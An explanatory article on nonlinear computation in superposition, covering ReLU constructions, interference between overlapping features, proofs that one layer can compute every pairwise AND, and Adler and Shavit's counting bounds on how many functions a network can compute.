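# Nonlinear computation in superposition: whether neural networks can do it, and why it is hard to build by hand

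## What it means to compute more functions than there are neurons

In computation in superposition, one layer of a neural network evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Many functions share each neuron, which does little harm as long as each input needs only a few of them. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. It grew out of the observation that networks seem to store far more concepts than they have neurons. That observation does not settle the harder questions of whether a network can also compute with those concepts while they overlap, what trade-offs this would involve, and whether training finds such solutions.

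### How weights make a nonlinear function

A layer receives a list of numbers. Each neuron multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In most research on superposition, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for a total z, so positive totals stay the same and negative ones become zero. The number of neurons in the layer is its width. Without the ReLU, stacked layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. The network's only nonlinearity comes from the bend at zero in each neuron's ReLU, with one bend per neuron.

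A single ReLU neuron can compute a logical AND. Let x1 and x2 be inputs that are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals 1 when both inputs are 1. When only one input is 1, the sum inside the ReLU is 0, and when neither is, the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. The absolute value takes two neurons, one for each side of zero: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the absolute value in its experiment on computing with shared neurons because this construction is so simple.

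Sums of ReLUs can also trace any continuous curve made of straight segments, because each added neuron changes the slope at one point. Take x² between 0 and 1 and cut the interval into four equal parts. The straight lines joining the points on the curve have slopes 1/4, 3/4, 5/4 and 7/4, which gives

x² ≈ ¼·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(x − ¼) + ½·ReLU(x − ½) + ½·ReLU(x − ¾).

The sum is exact at the ends of each segment and worst in the middle. At x = 1/8, the true value is 1/64 and the sum gives 1/32, so the error is 1/64, which is the maximum. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) shows that 2^m equal segments leave an error of 2^(−2m−2), so doubling the number of segments cuts the error to a quarter. A deep network needs fewer neurons to do this. Yarotsky's network folds the interval onto itself repeatedly, and each fold doubles the number of segments. *Error Analysis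 of Deep Learning* (2026) restates the construction with at most five neurons per layer, however fine the approximation.

Squares then yield products, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. With the four-segment square, multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1 takes twelve neurons, and the answer can still be off by 1/32. (The network has to halve x + y before squaring it and scale the result back up, which magnifies the error.)

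So a single function can use up several neurons, and there are many useful functions. A thousand yes/no inputs form 499,500 pairs, and a layer that computes each pair's AND in a separate neuron needs as many neurons as pairs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive solution. A more descriptive name is the dedicated-neuron solution, since every function gets its own neuron, and if the neurons run out, the network doesn't compute the remaining functions. Sharing neurons between functions is attractive because most dedicated neurons are idle when few inputs are on. If ten of the thousand inputs are on, only 45 of the ANDs are true, and the other 499,455 neurons output zero.

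### Features, sparsity and interference

A feature is a property of the input, or a computed result, whose value the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. They use a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Features are sparse when only a few of them are nonzero on any one input. Many plausible features of language are sparse. For example, most words in most texts have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

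In a linear representation, each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers with one entry per dimension of the layer. The state of the layer is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. A readout recovers a feature's value by taking a weighted sum of the layer's outputs. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, every readout is exact, but an n-dimensional space has room for only n such directions. If the directions only need to be almost at right angles, it has room for a number exponential in n. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions represents them in superposition. This causes interference, which means the readout of one feature picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

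The smallest case puts two features into one dimension. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second −1, so the layer holds the single number h = f1 − f2. The first feature is read out as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). For yes/no features, both readouts are correct unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and the layer holds 0, as it does when neither is on. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when sharing the dimension reduces the error. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p² when the features share the dimension, and p when one feature is stored exactly and the other is always reported as zero. At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, and at p = 0.5 they are equal.

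Three features fit in a plane if their directions are unit vectors 120° apart. The overlap of any two directions, measured by their dot product, is then −1/2. We call the features A, B and C, and read each one along its own direction.

| Features on, each with value 1 | Readouts of A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

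With one feature on, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two on, both values are recovered at half strength. With all three on, they cancel completely, so no decoder could tell this state from one with no features on.

The same bookkeeping holds in any number of dimensions. If feature j has direction w_j and v_i is the readout for feature i, then

readout of i = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) f_j.

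The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Wider layers allow smaller overlaps, but not arbitrarily small ones. Among 1,000 unit vectors in 100 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.095. If all overlaps were about that size, three active features could shift the readout of a fourth by at most 0.3, but 300 could shift it by nearly 30. This is why every scheme of this kind depends on sparsity.

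### From storing values to computing new ones

Everything so far concerns recovering stored values. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) asks whether a model can also implement more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinearities when its inputs are sparse. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, define computation in superposition slightly differently. They require the network to have fewer neurons than input features, and the inputs and the outputs to overlap as well. Hänni and colleagues treat both the case in which each input has its own coordinate and the harder case in which inputs share directions.

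The claim that a network computes more functions than it has neurons is interesting only if none of those functions is a weighted sum of the others and the inputs. For example, if one neuron computes the AND of x1 and x2, weighted sums give OR (x1 + x2 − AND) and exclusive or (x1 + x2 − 2·AND). This produces three nonlinear functions from one neuron, but only AND required the neuron's nonlinearity.

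Being able to store features does not imply being able to compute functions of them, because a readout is only a weighted sum, and the AND of two features is not a weighted sum of the two. The nonlinearity has to come from the neurons, and a shared neuron applies it to a mixture of features. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) outputs 1 when exactly two of its three inputs are on, but the output is the same for all three pairs. To tell the pairs apart, a network has to spread each function over a different group of neurons. The universal AND construction of Hänni and colleagues does this by connecting neurons to random subsets of the inputs.

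Interference also behaves differently once a ReLU acts on it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that in storage the interference between two features is just their dot product, and calls the computational case more complex. For example, suppose a third feature leaks with weight 0.5 into a neuron meant to compute x1 AND x2. If x1 and x2 are both off, the leak raises the total from −1 to −0.5 and the ReLU still outputs zero, so the leak does no harm. If x1 alone is on, the same leak raises the total from 0 to 0.5, and the neuron outputs 0.5 when it should output zero. The error depends on what else is active, so a fixed table of overlaps can't describe it. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise says that compressing variables and reading them out again does not show how to compute on them in compressed form.

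### When a function counts as computed

Weighted sums of n neuron outputs and a constant can produce at most n + 1 linearly independent functions. If a layer has to compute more such functions than that, and each is read out linearly, at least one readout must be wrong on some input. A definition of "computed" therefore has to allow errors, and the choice of which errors to allow matters a great deal.

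Hänni and colleagues compare three definitions for yes/no features. In these definitions, a(x) stands for the layer's outputs on input x, f(x) for the correct answer (0 or 1), and r for the readout weights.

The loosest definition, linear separability, requires only that r · a(x) be higher on every input where f is 1 than on every input where f is 0. It sets no minimum gap, so a readout that is 0.501 whenever f is 1 and 0.499 whenever f is 0 meets the definition.

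The stricter definition, ε-linear representation, requires |r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε on every admissible input. The readout is then within ε of 1 whenever the answer is yes and within ε of 0 whenever it is no, so the next layer can use it. Suppose two features can each be read to within 0.1, and a neuron in the next layer adds their readouts, subtracts 1 and applies its ReLU. The sum before the ReLU is within 0.2 of x1 + x2 − 1, so the neuron's output is within 0.2 of the true AND, which means at least 0.8 for yes and at most 0.2 for no. The answer is still clear, but the error may have doubled, which matters in deep networks.

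Separable features give no such assurance. Take points in a square whose two coordinates run from −1 to 1, and let the features be "the first coordinate is positive" and "the second coordinate is positive". Both are separable, since each coordinate is its own readout. Adding the coordinates doesn't separate their AND, because the sum ranks (1, −0.01), where the AND is false, far above (0.01, 0.01), where it is true. A single layer can still make the AND separable. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and three neurons compute it as ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Hänni and colleagues argue that no single layer of any width can do this, because a layer's output changes only so fast while true and false points lie arbitrarily close together. Their argument establishes only that no layer can bring the AND within a fixed error below 1/2 over the whole square,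 since the points (0.001, 1) and (−0.001, 1) must get nearly the same readout. In a layer full of overlapping features, interference of a few hundredths would flip the answer for such points. A layer should therefore meet the stricter definition if other layers must build on its results.

The remaining definition, ReLU-linear representation, applies a ReLU to each readout and requires only that the total error be small on average over inputs. Elhage and colleagues measure recovery in their storage models this way, and it suits the arrangements above. The triangle leaves raw readouts of −1/2 for absent features, which the ReLU sets to zero. For the pair of opposite directions, Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout explains more than half of either feature's variance, however sparse the features are, while the ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. But this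 cleanup takes one ReLU per feature, so a network that cleaned up every feature before using it would need as many neurons as features, which superposition is meant to avoid. The average error can also be small even if the readout fails badly on rare inputs.

### Three meanings of "inefficient to construct"

Bounds on the number of neurons a construction needs usually take the form Õ(g(m)), meaning the number grows no faster than g(m) times a constant and some power of log m.

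Calling these networks inefficient to construct is ambiguous, because the complaint can refer to design effort, size or accuracy. Design effort is the work a person must do to find weights that perform the task and to show that they do. Size matters because a hand-built network may need many more neurons than a trained network that does the same job equally well. A network can be inefficient in one of these senses but not the other. A recipe that wires neurons to inputs at random takes only a few lines to write down but may need an enormous layer, while a compact trained network may use weights that nobody would have thought of.

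The accuracy of a superposed solution is judged against that of a dedicated-neuron solution of the same width. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, study a layer of 50 neurons that must compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each of 100 sparse inputs. Dedicated neurons compute 50 of the functions exactly and leave out the other 50. A superposed solution gets all 100 slightly wrong, and whether it is better depends on how the errors are added up. Suppose, for illustration, that each omitted function has an error of 1 and each function in the superposed solution has an error of 0.75. The squared errors add up to 50 for the dedicated neurons and about 56 for the superposed solution, so the dedicated neurons are better by that measure. Fourth powers give large errors more weight, and the totals become 50 and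 about 32, which favors the superposed solution.

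## Proofs that one layer can compute every pairwise AND

In the universal AND task, a layer receives m yes/no inputs, at most s of which are on at once, and must make the AND of every pair readable. Hänni and colleagues consider the task solved if each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs has a linear readout that stays within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. The task comes from an earlier forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024), which gives the example of a vision model detecting a car by checking for wheels at the bottom of the image AND windows at the top. ANDs are a natural starting point because weighted sums of them can express any yes/no function.

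The dedicated-neuron solution makes no errors, but it takes m(m−1)/2 neurons, which is 4,950 for 100 inputs and 19,900 for 200.

If the allowed error ε is at least 1/4, the task needs no neurons. The weighted sum (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4 when neither input is on, 1/4 when one is and 3/4 when both are, so it is always within 1/4 of the AND. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni discuss the objection that the inputs already contain the ANDs in roughly this sense. The objection fails when ε is below 1/4, because that accuracy requires neurons. A weighted sum rises by equal steps as the two inputs come on, while the AND stays at 0 and then jumps to 1, and no sequence of equal steps comes closer than 1/4 to all three values.

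### Connecting neurons to random subsets

The construction of Hänni and colleagues fits in three steps. Let d be the width of the layer and p a small probability.

1. For every neuron and every input, set the weight to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, independently each time.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron that reads n active inputs then outputs n − 1, or 0 if n is 0.
3. To read the AND of inputs i and j, average the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

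If i and j are both on, every neuron in that average outputs at least 1. If either is off, a neuron in the average outputs 0 unless other active inputs bring its count to at least two. So the readout never falls below the correct value. All of its error comes from other active inputs that reach the same neurons, and sparsity keeps that overlap rare.

A layer of ten neurons shows both the method and its weakness. Take six inputs, A to F, which form 15 pairs, and let each neuron read three of them: ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE and CDF. (This wiring is chosen by hand so that every pair shares exactly two neurons. Random wiring would leave some pairs in so small a layer with none.)

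| Inputs on | AND to read | Neurons that read both | Their outputs | Readout | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A and B | ABC, ABD | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | E and F | AEF, BEF | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | A and C | ABC, ACE | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B, E | A and C | ABC, ACE | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

When A and B are on, the readout for A and C is wrong because the neuron ABC also has B as an input. Three other pairs have the same problem, and the remaining ten false ANDs are exactly 0. A threshold at 3/4 would still classify all 15 pairs correctly. The threshold fails when A, B and E are on, because both neurons used in the readout for A and C then fire, and the false AND can't be distinguished from a true one.

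A plain weighted sum of the inputs has an error smaller than 1/2, so this layer is useful only as an illustration. The error shrinks if each pair of inputs shares many neurons but each group of three shares few. If A and C shared 100 neurons and only five of those also took B as input, the value in the third row of the table would be 0.05.

### How many neurons two or three inputs share

A neuron reads both members of a given pair with probability p², so a pair shares dp² neurons on average. A group of three shares dp³. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, which gives these expected numbers:

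- neurons that read one given input: dp = √d · log²m
- neurons that read two given inputs: dp² = log⁴m
- neurons that read three given inputs: dp³ = log⁶m/√d

Larger values of p create more interference, but smaller values leave some pairs without a common neuron. At p = 1/√d, a pair shares one neuron on average, and about 37% of pairs share none. The extra factor of log²m prevents this by raising the average to log⁴m. By a standard bound on sums of independent events, the chance that a pair's number of shared neurons differs from this average by more than log³m is at most 2·exp(−(log m)²/3). This bound falls faster than any power of 1/m, so for large m, all the pairs are close to the average with high probability.

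The error follows from these counts. Suppose r inputs other than i and j are on. Of the neurons that read both i and j, a fraction dp³/dp² = p also read any given one of these r inputs. If i and j are both on, each of these neurons outputs 1 plus the number of other active inputs it reads, so their average, the readout, is about 1 + rp. If only one of the two is on, the readout is about rp. If neither is on, a neuron has to read at least two of the other active inputs to output anything, and the readout is about r²p²/2, which is much smaller.

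The error is therefore at most about sp = s·log²m/√d, so reducing it to ε takes roughly s²·log⁴m/ε² neurons. Hänni and colleagues use a looser error bound, log⁴m/√d, which gives log⁸m/ε². With s fixed, both are Õ(1/ε²). Halving the error takes four times as many neurons, but for a given error the neuron count grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of inputs. The dedicated-neuron solution grows as m².

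The theorem states that one fixed layer works on every allowed input. The proof uses random wiring and a counting argument to show this. There are only about m^s inputs with at most s features on, and a random wiring fails on any particular one with a probability that falls faster than every power of 1/m. For large m, the chance that it fails on at least one of them is therefore below 1, so at least one wiring works on all of them, and in practice almost any random wiring would.

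These estimates assume that the counts stay near their averages, which is not true for groups of three in very wide layers. Once √d exceeds log⁶m, most groups of three share no neuron, but some share one, and that neuron shifts an average over log⁴m neurons by 1/log⁴m. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, estimates the variance of a readout in this construction at about s/(√d·log²m), so the typical deviation shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the width. It shrinks this slowly because a pair shares log⁴m neurons however wide the layer is, so widening the layer does not give the readout more neurons to average over. A very accurate layer would need a larger p than this construction uses.

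### Inputs that are themselves in superposition

So far each input has had its own coordinate. In a deep network the inputs are usually results from an earlier layer, and there may be more of them than dimensions. Suppose m features share d dimensions, and each feature has a direction of length 1 that is nearly perpendicular to the others. Hänni and colleagues keep the same random subsets but replace each input with its readout. A neuron that took inputs 3, 7 and 20 now has as its weights the sum of the directions of features 3, 7 and 20. This adds no layers.

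It does add a new error, because each neuron now picks up a little interference through every feature in its subset, including the features that are off. The subset has about mp members. If their directions are random, they add up to a vector of length about √(mp), whose accidental overlap with a state made of s active features is about √(mps/d). With p close to 1/√d, this is √(ms)/d^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. The error stays small only while m is below about d^(3/2), the same limit that Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni reach. The layer therefore needs a width of about m^(2/3), which matches the figure in the later paper's abstract for computing every pairwise AND in one layer when the inputs are in superposition.

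The theorem in the body of that paper gives a smaller width, Õ(√m/ε²), but the only justification in its proof sketch is that a careful count of the error terms gives this result. The estimate above does not support √m for this particular wiring, though the same paper's theorem on random weights supports that width, at least for inputs with exactly s features on, because it allows m to grow as any fixed power of d. In either case, the layer has fewer neurons than input features, and far fewer than pairs of features.

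A layer can handle even more features if it computes only some of the ANDs. In a variant by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, each pair on a chosen list gets its own random set of about log⁴m neurons, and each feature connects to all the sets that belong to its pairs. The number of features connected to a neuron then depends on the length of the list, not on the total number of features. They calculate that the list can contain about as many pairs as the layer has weights, up to logarithmic factors, even if m grows faster than any power of d. A feature that appears in very many pairs would connect to too many neurons, so Hänni and colleagues split the list into more balanced parts and compute each part with a separate block of neurons.

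### Larger ANDs and small logic circuits

ANDs of n inputs need two changes to the recipe. The bias becomes −(n−1), so that a neuron fires only when n of its inputs are on, and p rises to log²m/d^(1/n), so that every group of n inputs still shares enough neurons. Hänni and colleagues state that a width of Õ(n/ε²) suffices, but their proof sketch shows only that the interference vanishes as the layer grows. By the reasoning used for pairs, the error is about sp, which is now s·log²m/d^(1/n), so the width grows as 1/ε^n. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni acknowledge that denser connections make the interference shrink more slowly. With a million neurons, ignoring s and the logarithms, the error would be 0.001 for pairs, 0.01 for triples and 0.03 for groups of four.

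Larger ANDs don't always need neurons of their own. If p is large enough for groups of three inputs to share many neurons, the ordinary layer with bias −1 also contains the triple ANDs. The average output of the neurons that read a given group is the number of its members that are on, minus 1, or 0 if none is on. A AND B AND C equals the sum of the averages for the pairs AB, AC and BC, minus the average for the triple ABC. This gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 when all three inputs are on, and 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 when only A and B are on.

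If ANDs of every size can be read from a layer, the outputs of small logic circuits can be too. For example, "at least two of A, B and C" equals AB + AC + BC − 2·ABC, where AB stands for A AND B. In a circuit of two-input gates that is L levels deep, each output depends on at most 2^L of the original inputs. Hänni and colleagues therefore place 2^L − 1 blocks of neurons side by side, one for each size of AND from 2 to 2^L, and read each output as a weighted sum. One layer of width Õ(√m) can then emulate a circuit that computes m values per level, provided the circuit is shallow and few of its values are on at once.

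The number of blocks this method needs roughly doubles with each level, from 7 at three levels to 1,023 at ten. The weighted sums also magnify errors. The exclusive or of eight inputs takes only three levels, but the absolute values of the weights on its ANDs add up to 3,272, so an error of 0.001 in each AND could in the worst case shift the output by more than 3. The theorem gives an output error of Õ(m^(−1/3)), which is smaller than the paper's other results justify. Under the theorem for superposed inputs, an error that small would take more than m neurons, and the theorem on random weights gives a larger error, m^(−1/4), at a width of √m.

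### Random weights already make the ANDs readable

The layer's weights can also be random. Hänni and colleagues prove that if the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and the biases are zero, every pairwise AND can be read out to within ε once the layer has Ω̃(1/ε²) neurons, meaning at least 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. The designed layer has the same dependence on ε. Only the readout has to be designed. For inputs i and j, it adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights from i and j have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, and scales the result.

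Four neurons are enough to see why this works. Suppose their weights from A and B are the four combinations of +1 and −1, and all other inputs are off.

| Weights from A and B | Sign in the readout | Output, both on | Output, only A on | Output, only B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | + | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | − | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed sum | | 2 | 0 | 0 |

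Half of the signed sum is exactly the AND. When B is off, its weight doesn't affect a neuron's output but still determines that neuron's sign in the readout, so the outputs cancel in pairs. When both inputs are on, matching weights reinforce each other and opposite weights cancel, so the total input to the ReLU is more spread out across neurons with matching weights. The ReLU turns this difference in spread into a difference in average output.

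Other active inputs weaken the signal. If they add 3 to the total of all four neurons, the outputs with A and B both on become 5, 3, 3 and 1, and the signed sum is 0, because none of the neurons is near the bend in its ReLU. Only neurons whose other inputs roughly cancel contribute, and the share of such neurons falls as 1/√s. The false ANDs still cancel, whatever the other inputs add. In a random layer they cancel only on average, which leaves an error of order 1/√d.

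The scale of the readout therefore depends on how many inputs are on. For weights with variance 1, the signal per neuron is 0.234 with two inputs on, 0.169 with three and 0.083 with ten. A readout calibrated for ten active inputs would return about 2.8 instead of 1 if only A and B were on. The full proof avoids this by assuming that all input vectors have nearly the same length. To drop that assumption, Hänni and colleagues add a small network that equalizes the lengths, which increases the depth from one layer to three. The designed wiring needs no correction because its readout for a true AND stays close to 1 for any number of active inputs up to s.

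With d neurons and exactly three inputs on, the typical error of a readout is about 7.3/√d. An error of 0.1 therefore requires about 5,300 neurons, regardless of the total number of inputs. Keeping every pair within a fixed tolerance at once requires more neurons, by a factor that grows with log m.

Random weights also do better when the inputs are in superposition. In the designed layer, each neuron's weights are a sum of feature directions, which lets features that are off cause interference. A random neuron's weights contain no such sum, and features that are off contribute nothing to its input from the previous layer. The number of features can then be any fixed power of d, with an error of Õ(1/√d).

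The idea for this proof comes from neurons that square their total input instead of applying a ReLU. Let h be the state of the previous layer and w_i and w_j the directions of two features. The product (w_i · h)(w_j · h) is close to 1 if both features are on and close to 0 otherwise. Squares of weighted sums yield all products of two coordinates, so r² squaring neurons on an r-dimensional state make every such AND readable. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni found that squaring neurons can therefore handle a number of features exponential in the square root of the width, because r dimensions have room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. It was then an open problem why their ReLU layers did so much worse. The random-weights theorem, whose readout replaces the product with its sign, narrows the gap between ReLU and squaring neurons but doesn't close it.

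An experiment by Newgas fits the theorem. He froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readouts, which showed a pattern similar to the one in his fully trained networks, where training had found a dense circuit. He concludes that any logic circuit can be read, with some error, from sparse yes/no features whose directions are random enough. However, the frozen layer he shows had 10,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, so the experiment tests the pattern of the readouts but not whether a layer can use fewer neurons than pairs.

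The theorem shows that the right readout can recover the AND of any pair of features, but not that any part of the network applies such a readout. Nothing in an untrained layer does, yet the readouts exist for every pair, including pairs that no task would ever need. Hänni and colleagues conclude that in trained networks, too, a successful linear probe (a readout fitted to data) is weak evidence that the model uses the concept the probe detects. They suggest this may explain a finding by Sam Marks, who could read the exclusive or of arbitrary pairs of features from language models. Shi and colleagues add that the proof builds its readouts from the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a limited number of examples will find them.

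### What the proofs assume

The neuron counts in all these theorems exclude the readouts. The designed layer has m(m−1)/2 readouts, each with about log⁴m nonzero weights, so a network that used all of them would need at least as many readout weights as there are pairs. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni picture later parts of a practical network reading the few ANDs they need, and do not suppose that any such network contains a layer that reads out every pair.

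The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. If A and B are both 0.6, a neuron that reads them outputs 0.2, which is neither their product (0.36) nor their minimum (0.6). Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that features with many possible values are common in real networks, but leave them to future work. They also say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

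The theorems assume that the number of active inputs, s, is fixed and doesn't grow with m. The designed layer's error is proportional to s, so ten times as many active inputs require about a hundred times as many neurons for the same accuracy. If s reaches √d/log²m, the readout of a false AND rises to about 1 and the method fails completely.

Finally, the results hold for sufficiently large m, and the Õ notation omits large powers of log m. With 1,000 inputs and natural logarithms, the formula for p gives a value below 1 only if the layer has more than 2,277 neurons. With a million inputs and base-2 logarithms, as Shi and colleagues point out, the factor log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. The theorem therefore doesn't establish at what practical size the construction starts to save neurons.

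## Upper limits on how many functions a network can compute

The universal AND results show how few neurons can be enough. Adler and Shavit proved the first lower limits on how many are needed, in work posted in 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. For tasks such as rearranging features or computing a chosen list of ANDs, a network with m′ output features needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ weights, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. A layer can store a number of features exponential in n, and until this work no known result ruled out computing that many.

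### Counting the settings of a network

If a network's architecture is fixed, its weights determine which function it computes, so different functions require different weights. For example, a network that can be set to put three items in any of their 3! = 6 possible orders needs at least six weight settings. Two bits provide only four settings, so the weights must hold at least three bits. In general, a network that can be set to compute any of N different functions needs weights that hold at least log₂N bits.

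Adler and Shavit prove this by using the network's weights to encode messages. Each of N possible messages is matched to a different function, and the sender transmits only the weights of a network that computes the matching function. The receiver runs that network on every input to identify the function, and therefore the message. If most functions needed fewer than log₂N bits of weights, this scheme would compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections.

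The simplest family of functions considered here consists of permutations, in which each output copies a different input. A million features can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways, so specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. A square layer, with n inputs and n neurons, has n² weights. To store that many bits, it needs about 4,300 neurons at one bit per weight, or about 1,100 at sixteen bits per weight.

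In general, log₂(m′!) is about m′·log₂m′ − 1.44·m′. Setting n² proportional to this means that the width n grows as √(m′ log m′). The step from bits to neurons assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. Without these assumptions, a narrower network could be enough if it had more layers or extremely precise weights.

The limit leaves plenty of room for superposition. A square layer of 4,096 neurons with 16-bit weights holds 268 million bits, enough to distinguish all the permutations of about 12 million features, or nearly 3,000 features per neuron.

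Allowing mistakes complicates the proof. If the functions in a family differ on only one input, a network that gets that input wrong can serve for all of them without using any bits to choose between them. Adler and Shavit therefore count only functions that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, where ε is the fraction the network may get wrong. The network's behavior is then still closer to the intended function than to any other, as in an error-correcting code. For permutations, at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! functions differ by this much, so tolerating errors lowers the requirement only a little. A network for a million features that may be wrong on a tenth of its inputs still needs 14.5 million bits, or 3,800 neurons at one bit per weight.

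### The bound for pairwise ANDs

Adler and Shavit apply the same count to ANDs by fixing m′ pairs of inputs and considering all m′! orders in which the network might have to output their ANDs. Turning on only the two members of one pair makes exactly one output true, so these inputs are enough to tell the orders apart. The limit therefore holds even if no more than two features are ever on.

Much of the bound comes from the order of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters, the network needs fewer bits. With 1,000 inputs, which form 499,500 pairs, the two contributions are:

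| ANDs to compute | Bits to choose the pairs | Bits to order the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70,700 | 118,000 |
| 249,750 | 499,000 | 4.1 million |
| 499,500 | 0 | 8.7 million |

Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds depend on order and may overstate the difficulty of tasks where order doesn't matter. They still prove that, for unordered lists of at most half of all pairs, the number of bits must grow in proportion to m′, even if the network errs on almost an eighth of the test inputs. The bound disappears when the list contains every pair, because there is only one such list.

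### A construction that comes close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also build a network that computes any list of m′ pairwise ANDs, or any permutation, with O(√m′ · log m′) neurons, O(m′ log²m′) weights and a fixed number of layers. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and its answers are exact when at most two inputs are on. For a million outputs, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000.

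Each feature has a codeword, a random set of about log m neurons, and the layer's state is the sum of the active features' codewords. Averaging the neurons in a codeword gives about 1 if its feature is on and a value on the order of 1/log m if it is off. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) give a formula for the smallest possible leakage, the weight with which a linear readout of one feature picks up the others. For a million features in 4,300 neurons, the formula implies a typical weight of at least 0.015. They also point out that a threshold can still recover yes/no values exactly, and Adler and Shavit rely on this.

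To permute features, the network could expand its state into m separate values, rearrange them and compress them again. All three steps are linear, so the designer multiplies their matrices in advance, and the finished network applies the n × n product and never computes the m separate values. ReLUs then remove the small errors that remain.

For ANDs, the construction gives a codeword to each output and connects both inputs of the pair to it. Adler and Shavit call this an output channel. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, illustrate it with x3 AND x6, x2 AND x4, and x7 AND x9. Suppose these outputs have the codewords {1, 4, 7}, {2, 4, 9} and {3, 7, 8}, where the numbers stand for neurons, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If x3 and x6 are on, neurons 1, 4 and 7 each receive 2 and output 1, and the rest output 0. The averages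 over the three codewords are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, so a threshold at 1/2 gives the right answers. If x3 and x2 are on, only neuron 4 outputs anything, and the averages are 1/3, 1/3 and 0. (Nine neurons for three ANDs save nothing, of course. The saving comes in large layers, where codewords are a tiny fraction of the width.)

An input connects to the codeword of every AND it belongs to, so inputs that belong to too many ANDs share too many neurons by chance. If two inputs each belong to m′^(1/4) ANDs, each connects to about m′^(1/4) · log m′ of the layer's √m′ · log m′ neurons. They then share about log m′ neurons by chance, as many as a whole codeword contains. With more ANDs per input, accidental overlaps would outnumber the deliberate ones. For 100 million outputs, this limit is 100 ANDs per input.

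For ANDs of two inputs above this threshold, Adler and Shavit switch to the wiring of universal AND, in which each input has its own random set of neurons regardless of which ANDs it belongs to. This works because there can't be many such inputs. ANDs that combine a frequently used input with a rarely used one need a mixture of the two methods. If some inputs belong to more than √m′ ANDs, the network also needs a neuron that detects when two of them are on and shuts down the part of the network where they would cause many false positives.

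If up to v inputs can be active at once, the construction's width grows by a factor of order v · 2^v · log m, which is 10,240 · log m for v = 10. The lower limit has no such factor, so the two results are close only for extremely sparse inputs.

### Why storing features takes so much less

Storing m′ features takes only on the order of log m′ neurons if few of them are on at once, so Adler and Shavit describe the gap between storing and computing as exponential. The gap arises because the activations only have to identify which features are on, while the weights have to specify the function being computed. If at most two of a million features are on, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible states, so the activations only need to carry 39 bits, in a form that readouts can use. The weights of a permutation network have to specify where each of the million features goes, which takes 18.5 million bits.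 Each additional feature adds about 20 bits to what the weights have to specify and almost nothing to what the activations have to carry.

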